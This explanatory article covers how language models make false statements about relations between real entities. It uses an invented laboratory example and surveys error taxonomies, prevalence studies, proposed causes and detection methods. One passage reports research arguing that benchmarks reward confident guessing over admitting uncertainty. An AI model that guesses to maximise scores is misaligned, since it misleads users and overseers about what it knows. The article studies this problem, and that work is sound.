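# Entity-relationship errors in long text from language models, and how hallucination is measured claim by claim

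## What an entity-relationship error is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. The text usually reads well, but some of it is false. An entity is a particular person, organisation, place, work or event. An entity-relationship error is a false statement about how entities relate to one another, such as who held which role, what the relation was, when it held, which of two namesakes it concerns, or what caused what. These errors are less conspicuous than outright inventions, such as citations of articles that do not exist, which have received much public attention, because every entity in the sentence may be real.

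### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

Hallucination is the general word for false or unsupported output, though researchers disagree about its scope. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as output that looks credible but is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context the model received. Factuality is agreement with the world, which a checker judges against outside evidence such as an encyclopedia. Faithfulness is agreement with a source document, such as an article the model had to summarise. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article is faithful but false, and correcting the mistake without saying so would make it true but unfaithful.

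Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to treating factuality as part of hallucination. They say a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or with the input, whereas factuality has to be judged against a reference outside the model. By this definition, a model that repeats a popular falsehood from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. The distinction matters to developers because teaching a model to decline uncertain questions reduces hallucination without adding to the model's knowledge. But it is hard to apply, since few people can inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues assume that the data include Wikipedia and write their test questions from it. Most studies of false claims compare a text with outside evidence or with a supplied document, so factuality and faithfulness are the more useful terms, and hallucination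 can keep its broad sense.

### Writing down what a sentence asserts

A compact notation makes it easier to say where a sentence goes wrong. A triple records a fact as subject, relation and object: (Ortiz, founded, laboratory). Dates, places and conditions do not fit into three slots, so the full form adds qualifiers, each a pair of an attribute *a* and its value *v*:

(s, r, o, (a₁, v₁), (a₂, v₂), …)

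*Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same form, ⟨r; e₁, …, eₖ; a⟩, with the relation first, then any number of entities, then attributes such as dates and quantities. In both forms, the order of the entities matters. (Ortiz, taught, Deng) and (Deng, taught, Ortiz) have the same parts, but at most one of them is true of a given classroom.

The following account is invented, and so are the people and the laboratory in it, but it will serve as the truth against which to measure mistakes:

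> Lena Ortiz founded the Harwick Laboratory in 1994. Her former student Paul Deng became its director in 2003. In 2005 the laboratory lost a government contract, and Deng then hired Ortiz's brother Marco.

Six triples hold most of it:

- (Ortiz, founded, Harwick Laboratory, (date, 1994))
- (Ortiz, taught, Deng)
- (Deng, became director of, Harwick Laboratory, (date, 2003))
- (Harwick Laboratory, lost, government contract, (date, 2005))
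- (Deng, hired, Marco)
- (Marco, brother of, Ortiz)

The word "then" adds a seventh assertion, whose subject and object are both events: (loss of the contract, came before, hiring of Marco).

### Five errors in the Harwick account

A model that writes "Deng taught Ortiz" has exchanged the roles, since in the story Ortiz taught Deng. "Marco is Ortiz's husband" links the right two people by the wrong relation. "Ortiz founded the laboratory in 2003" has a misplaced qualifier, because 2003 is the year of Deng's appointment.

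A model merges identities when it treats two people as one. Suppose another Paul Deng has a doctorate in chemistry, and the model attributes this doctorate to the Paul Deng who directs the laboratory. The statement is true of someone named Paul Deng. The notation would need two labels, Deng₁ and Deng₂, but the text uses one name for both.

The fifth error is a false connection. "Deng hired Ortiz's brother Marco. The laboratory lost a government contract." Each sentence is true, but in this order they suggest that the laboratory lost the contract because Deng hired the founder's brother. It had lost the contract before Marco arrived. The reader infers the false triple (hiring of Marco, caused, loss of the contract), which the text never states. Researchers have found that real model output also merges namesakes and reorders events.

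Suppose instead that the text says Deng hired a physicist named Ilse Varnholt, who does not exist. Someone who knows the laboratory may wonder who Varnholt is, and anyone who searches for the name finds nothing. But a search for the names in "Deng taught Ortiz" brings up pages on which Deng, Ortiz and the laboratory appear together, probably with the word "student" close by, and a hasty checker will take them as confirmation. Automatic scores can also miss this kind of error. Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026), in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, point out that measures which match entities between a summary and its source are insensitive to a wrong verb or a distorted link between those entities.

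Detectors mostly score higher on invented content than on other errors. Xu and colleagues trained a model to name the type of error in a text, using about 90,000 examples, most of them with an error that GPT-4o had inserted. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors found, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The model reached 81.5 on fabricated entities, 35.9 on errors in a single fact, and 26.9 on errors that involve several facts, such as confused people, periods or events. It labeled most of the cases it missed in the last two groups as free of hallucination. When Xu and colleagues added a retrieved Wikipedia passage, the three scores rose to 98.0, 37.8 and 52.2. The exact numbers are uncertain because the errors were synthetic and each type had fewer than 75 test cases, but the gap is wide. In *FRED* (2025), a fine-tuned version of the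 small model Phi-4 reached an F1 of 93.6 on invented statements, compared with 79.8 overall.

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) argue that a single reference is usually enough to correct a wrong name, whereas a made-up book, such as their example *The Messi Diaries*, requires a search through many sources to confirm that it does not exist. Their detector, FAVA, read only five documents per text. It scored 16.7 on invented statements and 25.0 on wrong relations in answers from ChatGPT, but 52.2 and 34.5 in answers from Llama2-Chat 70B. Although an invention takes a long time to prove, it is quick to suspect because a search for it finds nothing. A wrong relation between well-documented people gives no such signal.

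Invented names are easier to catch than false relations if the reader looks them up, but perhaps not otherwise. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed answers to scholarly questions. Before the researchers gave them a list of things to look for, only one to three experts mentioned any given type of hallucination, and they noticed false citation details only by chance, as when one expert saw mistakes in their own name. With the list, five experts found false citation details.

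### Where published taxonomies put these errors

Error categories are still unsettled, and three schemes divide them differently. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, judged summaries of news articles against the source, so their standard is faithfulness. They drew on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event as a predicate with participants and circumstances, and added types for links between sentences and for content that a reader cannot verify in the article. Mishra and colleagues checked answers written without a source document against the web and settled on six types. HAD, the newest scheme, has eleven types covering both faithfulness and factuality, four of them for factuality. The table applies the three schemes' definitions to the Harwick errors, with HAD's factuality types in the last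 column.

| Error | FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues | FAVA, Mishra and colleagues | HAD, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged roles | Entity | Relation | Factual Recall |
| Wrong relation | Predicate | Relation | Factual Recall |
| Misplaced qualifier | Circumstance | Entity | Factual Recall or Factual Inference |
| Merged identities | Entity or Out of Article | Entity or Contradictory Sentence | Factual Inference |
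| False connection | Discourse Link | no type | Factual Inference |
| Invented entity, for contrast | Out of Article | Invented | Fabricated Entity |

When a sentence reverses who did what to whom, FRANK classifies the mistake as an Entity error because the wrong participants fill the slots around the verb. FAVA classifies it as a Relation error, as in the sentence that Lionel Messi "acquired" the football club PSG, where "acquired" is corrected to "was acquired by". Both labels are reasonable, since an editor can fix the sentence either by swapping the names, which fits the Entity label, or by reversing the verb, which fits the Relation label.

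Taxonomies also differ on how to classify wrong dates. In FRANK's example of a Circumstance error, a summary says an Ebola vaccine was approved in 2014, which the article gives as the year of the outbreak. The laboratory "founded in 2003" is a close match. In FAVA, a wrong birthday for Messi is an Entity error. Abdaljalil and colleagues define entity and relation errors by formula. In an entity error, the relation and attributes match the reference but at least one entity differs. In a relation error, the entities match but the relation or an attribute differs. A wrong date is therefore a relation error, unlike in FAVA. Read strictly, these definitions make exchanged roles an entity error, since each position now holds a different person.

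HAD divides errors by how many facts they involve. A Factual Recall Error is a mistake in any part of a single fact, while a Factual Inference Error involves several facts. Unlike FAVA, HAD therefore has a category for mixing up people who share a name or swapping cause and effect, but it puts a wrong name and a wrong relation under the same label. The two types are also hard to tell apart, and the model that Xu and colleagues trained often confused them.

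More recent schemes use narrower error types. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, sort errors in Arabic answers into 22 types, with separate ones for a wrong role or status, a wrong date, a wrong cause, and a real event that the answer assigns to the wrong actor or confuses with another event. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) has a misattribution category for content that is related to the evidence but attached to the wrong source, entity or status. Narrower types are harder to apply consistently. Bekhouche and colleagues measured agreement between experts and reviewers with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination and 0.80 for the narrow type. Mishra and colleagues' annotators agreed on whether an error was present for 75.1% of sentences, and on its type for 60.3%.

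### Two borderline cases

Suppose a text says "Deng hired Marco after he became director," which is true if "he" is Deng but states a false relation if "he" is Marco. Pagnoni and colleagues would mark this pronoun as a Coreference error, a type that includes references with no clear antecedent. An entity-relationship error requires a false statement, so the sentence counts as one only if its context leads the reader to take "he" as Marco, for instance because the paragraph is about Marco's career. Otherwise the sentence is merely unclear. Annotators struggle with such cases. When two of the three annotators of a FRANK sentence marked a Coreference error and the third disagreed, the third chose "no error" 69.7% of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people who have just read the article fill in the missing person without noticing.

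Omissions are harder to classify. In "Lena Ortiz founded the Harwick Laboratory. In 2005 it lost a government contract," both sentences are true, but because they leave out Deng, a reader may well conclude that Ortiz was in charge when the laboratory lost the contract. HAD has two categories that can cover omissions. Information Omission applies when the output leaves out details that the task required, whether or not anyone is misled; the example is a corrected sentence about a barking dog that no longer mentions the dog's foe. Factual Inference Error also lists the omission of key details among its causes, but applies only if the resulting facts are wrong. FAVA's annotators highlight stretches of erroneous text, so they have nothing to highlight when the error is an omission.

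In both cases, an annotator can write down the triple that an ordinary reader would take from the passage and check whether it is true. If the triple is false and the wording or order of the text suggests it, the passage contains an entity-relationship error, even if each sentence is true on its own. If an omission leaves a question open without suggesting a false answer, the text is only incomplete. Careful annotators will sometimes disagree about what an ordinary reader would infer. A rule that counted only explicit falsehoods would be easier to apply, but it would miss the false connection.

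### How common relation errors are

In the main results of Mishra and colleagues, Relation errors make up 4.7% of the errors in ChatGPT's answers and 2.8% of those in Llama2-Chat 70B's. An appendix to the same paper gives a different breakdown, with Relation errors at 2%. These figures are small, and the category is narrow. Wrong dates and real names in the wrong place count as Entity errors, which make up 48.3% of the errors overall. If a text wrongly credits Marco with founding the laboratory, an annotator who follows FAVA records an Entity error, even though the mistake is about who did what.

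Pagnoni and colleagues annotated 2,250 summaries by older systems and found at least one error in 60% of them. Predicate errors make up 10% of the errors, Circumstance errors 13%, Coreference errors 10% and Discourse Link errors 3%. Entity errors, which include exchanged roles as well as wrong names, account for 36%, and material from outside the article for 27%. Across all error types, the shares add up to more than 100% because one sentence can have several errors, so adding up the relational types would overstate their combined share. The Discourse Link figure is probably too low for longer texts, because 1,000 of the summaries had no second sentence to link to.

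Evidence from newer models is less specific, but it suggests that mistakes about real things outnumber inventions. Bekhouche and colleagues marked 2,419 erroneous passages in one Arabic model's answers. Factual contradictions, which include wrong names, numbers, definitions, roles, dates and causes, made up 58.9% of them, and fabrications made up 11.1%. The shares varied by subject, with fabrications rising to 28.7% in geography. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) describes 245 wrong answers that models gave to knowledge questions in Japanese. Many of these answers replaced the correct name with another real name of the same kind, such as Shinzo Abe for a different former prime minister. Neither source gives a separate share for relation errors. HAD and Halluverse-M^3 cannot be used to estimate one, because their makers inserted the errors and chose the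 proportions. The available shares therefore range from about 2%, if only wrong verbs and exchanged roles count as false relations, to roughly half, if every real name or date in the wrong place counts too.

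## Why models write false relations between real entities

Four proposed causes could each produce one of the errors in the Harwick account: the training objective, how attention retrieves information, how a model tracks which detail belongs to whom, and the order in which it learned a fact. The fifth error, the false connection, comes from the arrangement of true sentences, which these causes do not address. Researchers have studied the last three causes through interventions, changing one part of a model or its training to see whether the answers change. The evidence for the training objective is a proof and comparisons between models. The interventions used short, artificial texts, so none of them shows what caused a false relation in a long biography or report.

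### The training objective

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust a model so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The model minimises

−Σ log P(next token | previous tokens)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Each term measures how well the model predicted the text, and no term records whether the text was true. After "Marco is Ortiz's", a model that has read little or nothing about this family still has to spread its probability over possible next words. "Husband" will get a good share, because many sentences that link a man and a woman continue that way. The objective could produce the wrong relation in the Harwick account like this.

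Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that ordinary pretraining leads to errors even if every training sentence is true. They compare writing with an easier task, which is to sort plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. Half the statements in this imagined test come from the training distribution, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take the test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

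err ≥ 2 · err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_test is the share of test statements it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their true frequency. It is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss. So a model that cannot tell true from false statements on some subject will also write false ones about it.

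Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed: if many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all. The full bound, which holds with probability of at least 99%, is

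err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays m is 364, and with a billion examples the two middle terms together subtract only about one percentage point. Kinship is different. If Marco could only be Ortiz's brother, husband, son, father or cousin, m would be 4, and the bound would be empty because 2/4 is larger than 20%. The same theorem shows that a calibrated model could then bring its error rate down to about 16%, since one guess in five would be right. The argument is therefore stronger for dates and names than for relations with few alternatives. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

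The proof that errors are inevitable applies only to base models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed table and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors survive later training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has the higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t.

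OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to illustrate how grading only by right answers rewards guessing. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first. The comparison shows how many errors a model can avoid by declining, but it does not establish that grading caused the guessing, because the two models differ in other ways.

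One difficulty for this account is that models often do encode obscure facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it without the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. In leading models, popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in encoding, but often by more than 25 points in recall. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

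This makes a mistake about an obscure person weak evidence that the model never learned the fact. It does not refute the bound, because the bound estimates how many facts are missing from the training data, which probably includes Wikipedia. The bound does not predict how many false relations a long answer will contain, because Kalai and colleagues would count a biography with any falsehood in it as one error.

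### Retrieval by association

Most chatbots use an architecture called the transformer, which combines information from different parts of a text through attention. For each token, the model compares a query vector q with a key vector kᵢ for every earlier token and gives the earlier token a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector. The tokens that match best contribute most. Matches depend on associations learned in training, and no step in the calculation checks that an association holds in a given case. Suppose a search tool has put two pages in the prompt, one about the Paul Deng who directs the laboratory and one about the chemist. The name matches both pages, so the model may put the chemist's doctorate in the director's biography, which would produce the merged identity in the Harwick account.

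In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested a related prediction by comparing models with and without attention. Pythia models use attention, while Mamba models are state-space models, which instead carry forward a running summary of the text. Both families learned from the same data with the same tokenizer, so the researchers could compare five pairs of similar size, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

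One study used 111 facts, about half of them national capitals, and paired each with a plausible false version, such as Sydney as the capital of Australia. Each false version appeared among unrelated true statements at the start, middle and end of texts of 9 and 31 lines, for a total of 666 items. The study measured how often each model repeated the falsehood.

| Matched pair | Pythia (attention), of 666 | Mamba (state-space), of 666 |
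|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 312 | 271 |
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 |

The smallest models often could not read the planted line, so only the other four pairs are informative. At 2.8 billion parameters, the planted line misled only Pythia on 90 items and only Mamba on 6. Prior knowledge does not explain the gap, because on facts that both of these models could recall, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 long texts and Mamba in 210. Mamba was also able to find the line, since it repeated a planted true fact in 7 of the 8 cases where it could not recall the answer on its own. Without any supporting text, each model answered 3 of 200 SimpleQA questions correctly, but with scores that close to zero, the test could not have detected a modest difference in recall.

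Because the pairs share their training data, comparing these small models can show that architecture affects how often a false line in the prompt becomes a false answer, but not that attention alone is responsible, since the two families also differ in other parts. The models were not trained to follow instructions, and Sadi and colleagues leave open whether such training would make a model more or less likely to repeat claims from its prompt. Size did not help within the range they tested. Every Pythia model with 410 million parameters or more repeated the falsehood in at least 94.6% of the long texts.

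Two worked examples in the prompt asked the model to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the planted falsehood was following instructions, and its answer was correct if judged by faithfulness to the text. The experiment therefore measures how readily the prompt overrides what a model has learned. It is plausible that attention merges people who share a name, but the experiment included no namesakes, so it does not test this. An error of this kind can also spread, because the model continues from text that now contains the false statement. A second experiment in the same paper found that replacing the first wrong fact reduced later errors.

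### Binding details to the right entity

A model with the Harwick account in its prompt has to represent that 1994 goes with the founding and 2003 with Deng's appointment. Researchers call this binding. If the model attaches 2003 to the founding, it writes "Ortiz founded the laboratory in 2003", which is the misplaced qualifier. Binding concerns facts in the text the model is processing, not facts stored in its weights during training.

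Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag, or binding ID, to its internal representation of each item. For the k-th pair,

representation of the entity = f(entity) + b(k)
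representation of the attribute = g(attribute) + c(k)

where f and g encode the content and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the same tag. Alice and France carry the first tag, and Bob and Thailand the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing only the tags. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags from 500 samples and used it to swap the tags on the two countries. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because it now gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. When they swapped the tags on both the names and the countries, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the tags control the answers, at least for such texts. They also found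 that when two tags were nearly the same, the model could not reliably tell them apart, and accuracy dropped to about 50%, the level of chance.

Those experiments used two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that position in the list is only one of three signals models use to recall which items go together. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The researchers copied in an internal state from the model's reading of a second text, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. A model that relies on position should answer "jam", from the second pair in the original text. One that relies on the name should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original text. One that follows a direct pointer to the answer should say "pie".

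With 20 groups, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from groups close to the indicated position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the behaviour in a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

The first term is a bell curve centred on p, the group that position indicates, and its width σ increases toward the middle of the list. The terms in square brackets equal 1 for the group that the name (l) or the pointer (r) indicates, and 0 otherwise. For a small Gemma model, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 out of 1 to the actual answer probabilities, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

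The near misses occurred in runs where the researchers had made the signals disagree. They show where the position signal blurs, but they are not an error rate for normal use, in which the name and pointer signals usually correct it. In one model, however, the name signal weakened as the researchers put more filler text between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal had also nearly vanished for every group in the first half of the list except the first. In a history of the laboratory that lists twenty appointments and their dates, errors might therefore be most likely in the middle, where a model could give one director the next one's date.

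Sentence structure matters as well as length. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that Qwen3-32B keeps information about both the current and previous characters while reading a description. Changing the information about the previous character altered the answer to "who came after Alice?" but not to "who is tall?", although the stored information was enough to answer both. They then tested models on sentences that attach two people to one object, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". The models had to answer without written reasoning, which would have let them split the sentence up first. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open models often failed too, though most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly handled the combined sentences.

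Models make some binding errors even though the right answer is available in their internal state. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight pairs each, followed by a block of random tokens and a question. When a model answered wrongly, a simple classifier applied to its internal state found the right answer about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. In a second set-up with six pairs, they pushed the internal state towards the classifier's answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average, but it also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

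Binding has the most direct experimental support of the four causes, but only for very simple texts. *Legible Failures* used single-token answers. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) used boxes named by letters, single-token objects and one swap, and leaves natural narratives to future work. When Feng and Steinhardt transferred tags between tasks, tags from simple tasks gave 71–88% accuracy, while those from a task with attributes several tokens long gave 47%, against 33% by chance. Capable models may also have little trouble with plain lists, since Qwen2.5-14B, which is small by current standards, answered 97.9% of the eight-pair questions correctly. These studies do not establish how often binding fails in real prose, which adds pronouns, repeated surnames and people who change jobs.

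### The direction of a fact

A model may learn the sentence "Ortiz taught Deng", complete it correctly, and still fail to answer who taught Deng. Berglund and colleagues reported this kind of failure in 2023 and named it the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it more exactly. Training presents a fact A R B, and the test gives B and the inverse relation R⁻¹ and asks for A. The inverse of "taught" is "was taught by". Swapping the names but keeping the verb gives "Deng taught Ortiz", which reverses the roles as the Harwick account did. A model might well write that if it starts a sentence with Deng, links both names to teaching, and cannot produce Ortiz as the teacher.

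The failure follows from next-token training. The sentence "Ortiz taught Deng" trains the model to predict Deng from Ortiz, but never Ortiz from Deng. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this by changing the training. They trained models on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction scored near 0% on the reversals they had not seen. Training models to restore hidden words from the words on either side raised accuracy. On facts about fictional celebrities, it reached 45.0% for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and 86.4% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. When they never hid the first entity, so that the models never had to predict it, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they ran this check.

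Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the internal representation of a reversed fact was far from the original's. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step from one fact's representation to another led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The researchers caution that a more complicated link could exist.

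Other experiments support the role of word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separated order from meaning in a controlled set of facts and concluded that models' reversal failures do not come from misunderstanding inverse relations. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data of a one-billion-parameter model and raised its success on reversals from near zero to 50%.

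The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists the reversal curse as a fundamental failure, but the original description needs some revision for large models. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but were just as good at recognising the right answer in a multiple-choice list. The models had often learned the fact but failed to recall it when asked in reverse. Reasoning before answering helped with reverse questions in particular. The problem also mainly concerns facts learned in training, since models use information in the prompt more flexibly. A model given the Harwick account in its prompt is much more likely to say correctly who taught Deng.

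These experiments show that the direction of training affects which name a model can recall. They count how often a model fails to give the right name but do not record what it writes instead, so they do not establish that the direction of training causes exchanged roles in ordinary writing. A model that cannot recall Deng's teacher could say so or leave the teacher out. It writes a false relation only if it names someone else, which the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe would make more likely.

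## Why models miss these errors in their own text

A model that has wrongly written "Deng taught Ortiz" might still catch the mistake if something marked the sentence as doubtful. Without using an outside source, a developer could check the probability the model gave each word, its internal state as it wrote, whether it writes the same thing a second time, or its answer to a direct question about the sentence. These signals all work to some degree for wrong names and dates, but there is much less evidence that they work for wrong relations.

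### Token probability

The simplest score for a token is its term in the training objective, −log P(token | previous tokens), which is high when the token is unexpected. Suppose a model has read little about the Harwick Laboratory. After "Ortiz founded the laboratory in", it might give the correct year, 1994, a probability of 0.15 and spread the rest over other years. After "Marco is Ortiz's", it might give the incorrect word "husband" a probability of 0.6. With natural logarithms, "1994" scores 1.9 and "husband" scores 0.5, so a detector that flags every score above 1 would flag the correct year and miss the false relation.

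Exchanged roles are even harder to detect. Once the model has written "Deng taught", Ortiz is the obvious next name and gets a probability near 1. The model could have given "Deng" or "taught" a low probability, but that would mostly reflect freedom of wording. The sentence could have begun with Ortiz, the laboratory or a date, and "trained" or "supervised" would do as well as "taught".

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *HalluEntity*, measured how well scores of this kind find errors. They took 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, each with a list of claims labelled true or false, and matched each claim to the words that expressed it. In a sentence about "an American actor born on December 18, 1949", the nationality was right and the date wrong, so only the date counted as a hallucination. Their "entities" are short units of meaning of any kind, including ordinary phrases, and 15% of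 the 18,785 units were wrong. The researchers then ran the biographies through 17 other models and computed five scores from the probabilities these models gave each token.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B, one of the models, from an earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025). AUROC is the chance that a wrong unit scores higher than a correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Precision is the share of flagged units that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong units that are flagged. Both are measured at the threshold with the best F1.

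| Score | What raises it | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A low probability for the token | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | Many competing next tokens | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | Likely alternatives that contradict the token | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | A low probability for a token that matters to the sentence's meaning | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | A low probability, competing tokens, or doubt about earlier tokens | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

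The first three scores predict far too many hallucinations. CCP, or claim-conditioned probability, should in principle separate doubt about wording from doubt about facts. It takes the ten likeliest tokens at each position and computes

−log [P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradicting meaning))]

so that "trained" would not count against "taught". In this test, however, it reached its best F1 by flagging practically everything, with a precision equal to the share of wrong units in the data.

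The two scores that use context did better. SAR multiplies a token's score by how much the sentence's meaning changes without that token. It misses many names, because deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" barely changes the meaning. Focus adds to each token's score 0.9 times an attention-weighted average of the scores before it. If "Marco" had a high uncertainty score, some of that uncertainty would carry over to "husband", but correct words inherit uncertainty in the same way. Focus also gives a score of zero to every word outside a set of keywords, which would hide a wrong verb if the keywords are mainly nouns and names.

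The choice of score mattered more than the size or family of the model. All the scores did badly when errors were sparse, with F1 around 0.2 for biographies in which fewer than 10% of the units were wrong. Errors became more common towards the end of a sentence, rising from 9% of the first six words to 36% of the last six. By then the earlier words have narrowed the choice of next word, and Yeh and colleagues found that scores without Focus's correction tend to be overconfident there. The object of a relation and its date also often come near the end of an English sentence.

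More recent detectors have improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. In *Enoki* (2026), GPT-5.2 with only a prompt reached an AUROC of 0.78 on the same biographies, about the same as Focus with the much smaller Llama3-8B. The best system extracted facts from the text and verified them explicitly. Its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.80, but its average precision across thresholds was 0.55, compared with 0.37 for prompted GPT-5.2.

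These figures cover all kinds of errors, and neither study gives a separate figure for false relations. The labels are also hard to apply to relations. If "Deng taught Ortiz" is false, but both people and a link between them are real, an annotator has to decide which of the three words to mark as wrong.

### Probes of the internal state

A model's internal state may contain information that does not appear in its text. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier whose input is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built probes that score each token as the model writes it (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025).

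They first had models write long answers about people, court cases, research topics and other subjects rich in detail. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out names, dates, citations and similar spans of text, and labeled each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels count as hallucinated. Every token takes the label of its span, and tokens outside any span count as correct. The probe computes

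pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the internal state at token i, taken about 95% of the way through the model's layers, w and b are the values that training adjusts, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

A whole span may be labeled "hallucinated" when only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. Training therefore starts by comparing the probe's output with the label at every token, and gradually shifts to comparing only the highest score in each span. A stronger version of the probe is trained together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers.

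On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the plain probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the LoRA version 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a score based on token probability. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of supported spans, the LoRA probe found 72% of the hallucinated spans in the 70B model's answers and 68% in those from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In an answer with 100 details, 20 of them false, a detector with 70% recall and the same 10% false-alarm rate would catch 14 errors, miss 6 and wrongly flag 8 true details. On short trivia questions, the same kind of probe found over 90% of the errors.

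Errors in the labels make these figures less reliable. Obeso and colleagues tested the labeling process on 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages into which a model had inserted 904 errors. The process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged spans. It correctly labeled every span it picked out that contained an inserted error, so the errors it missed were all in text it never picked out.

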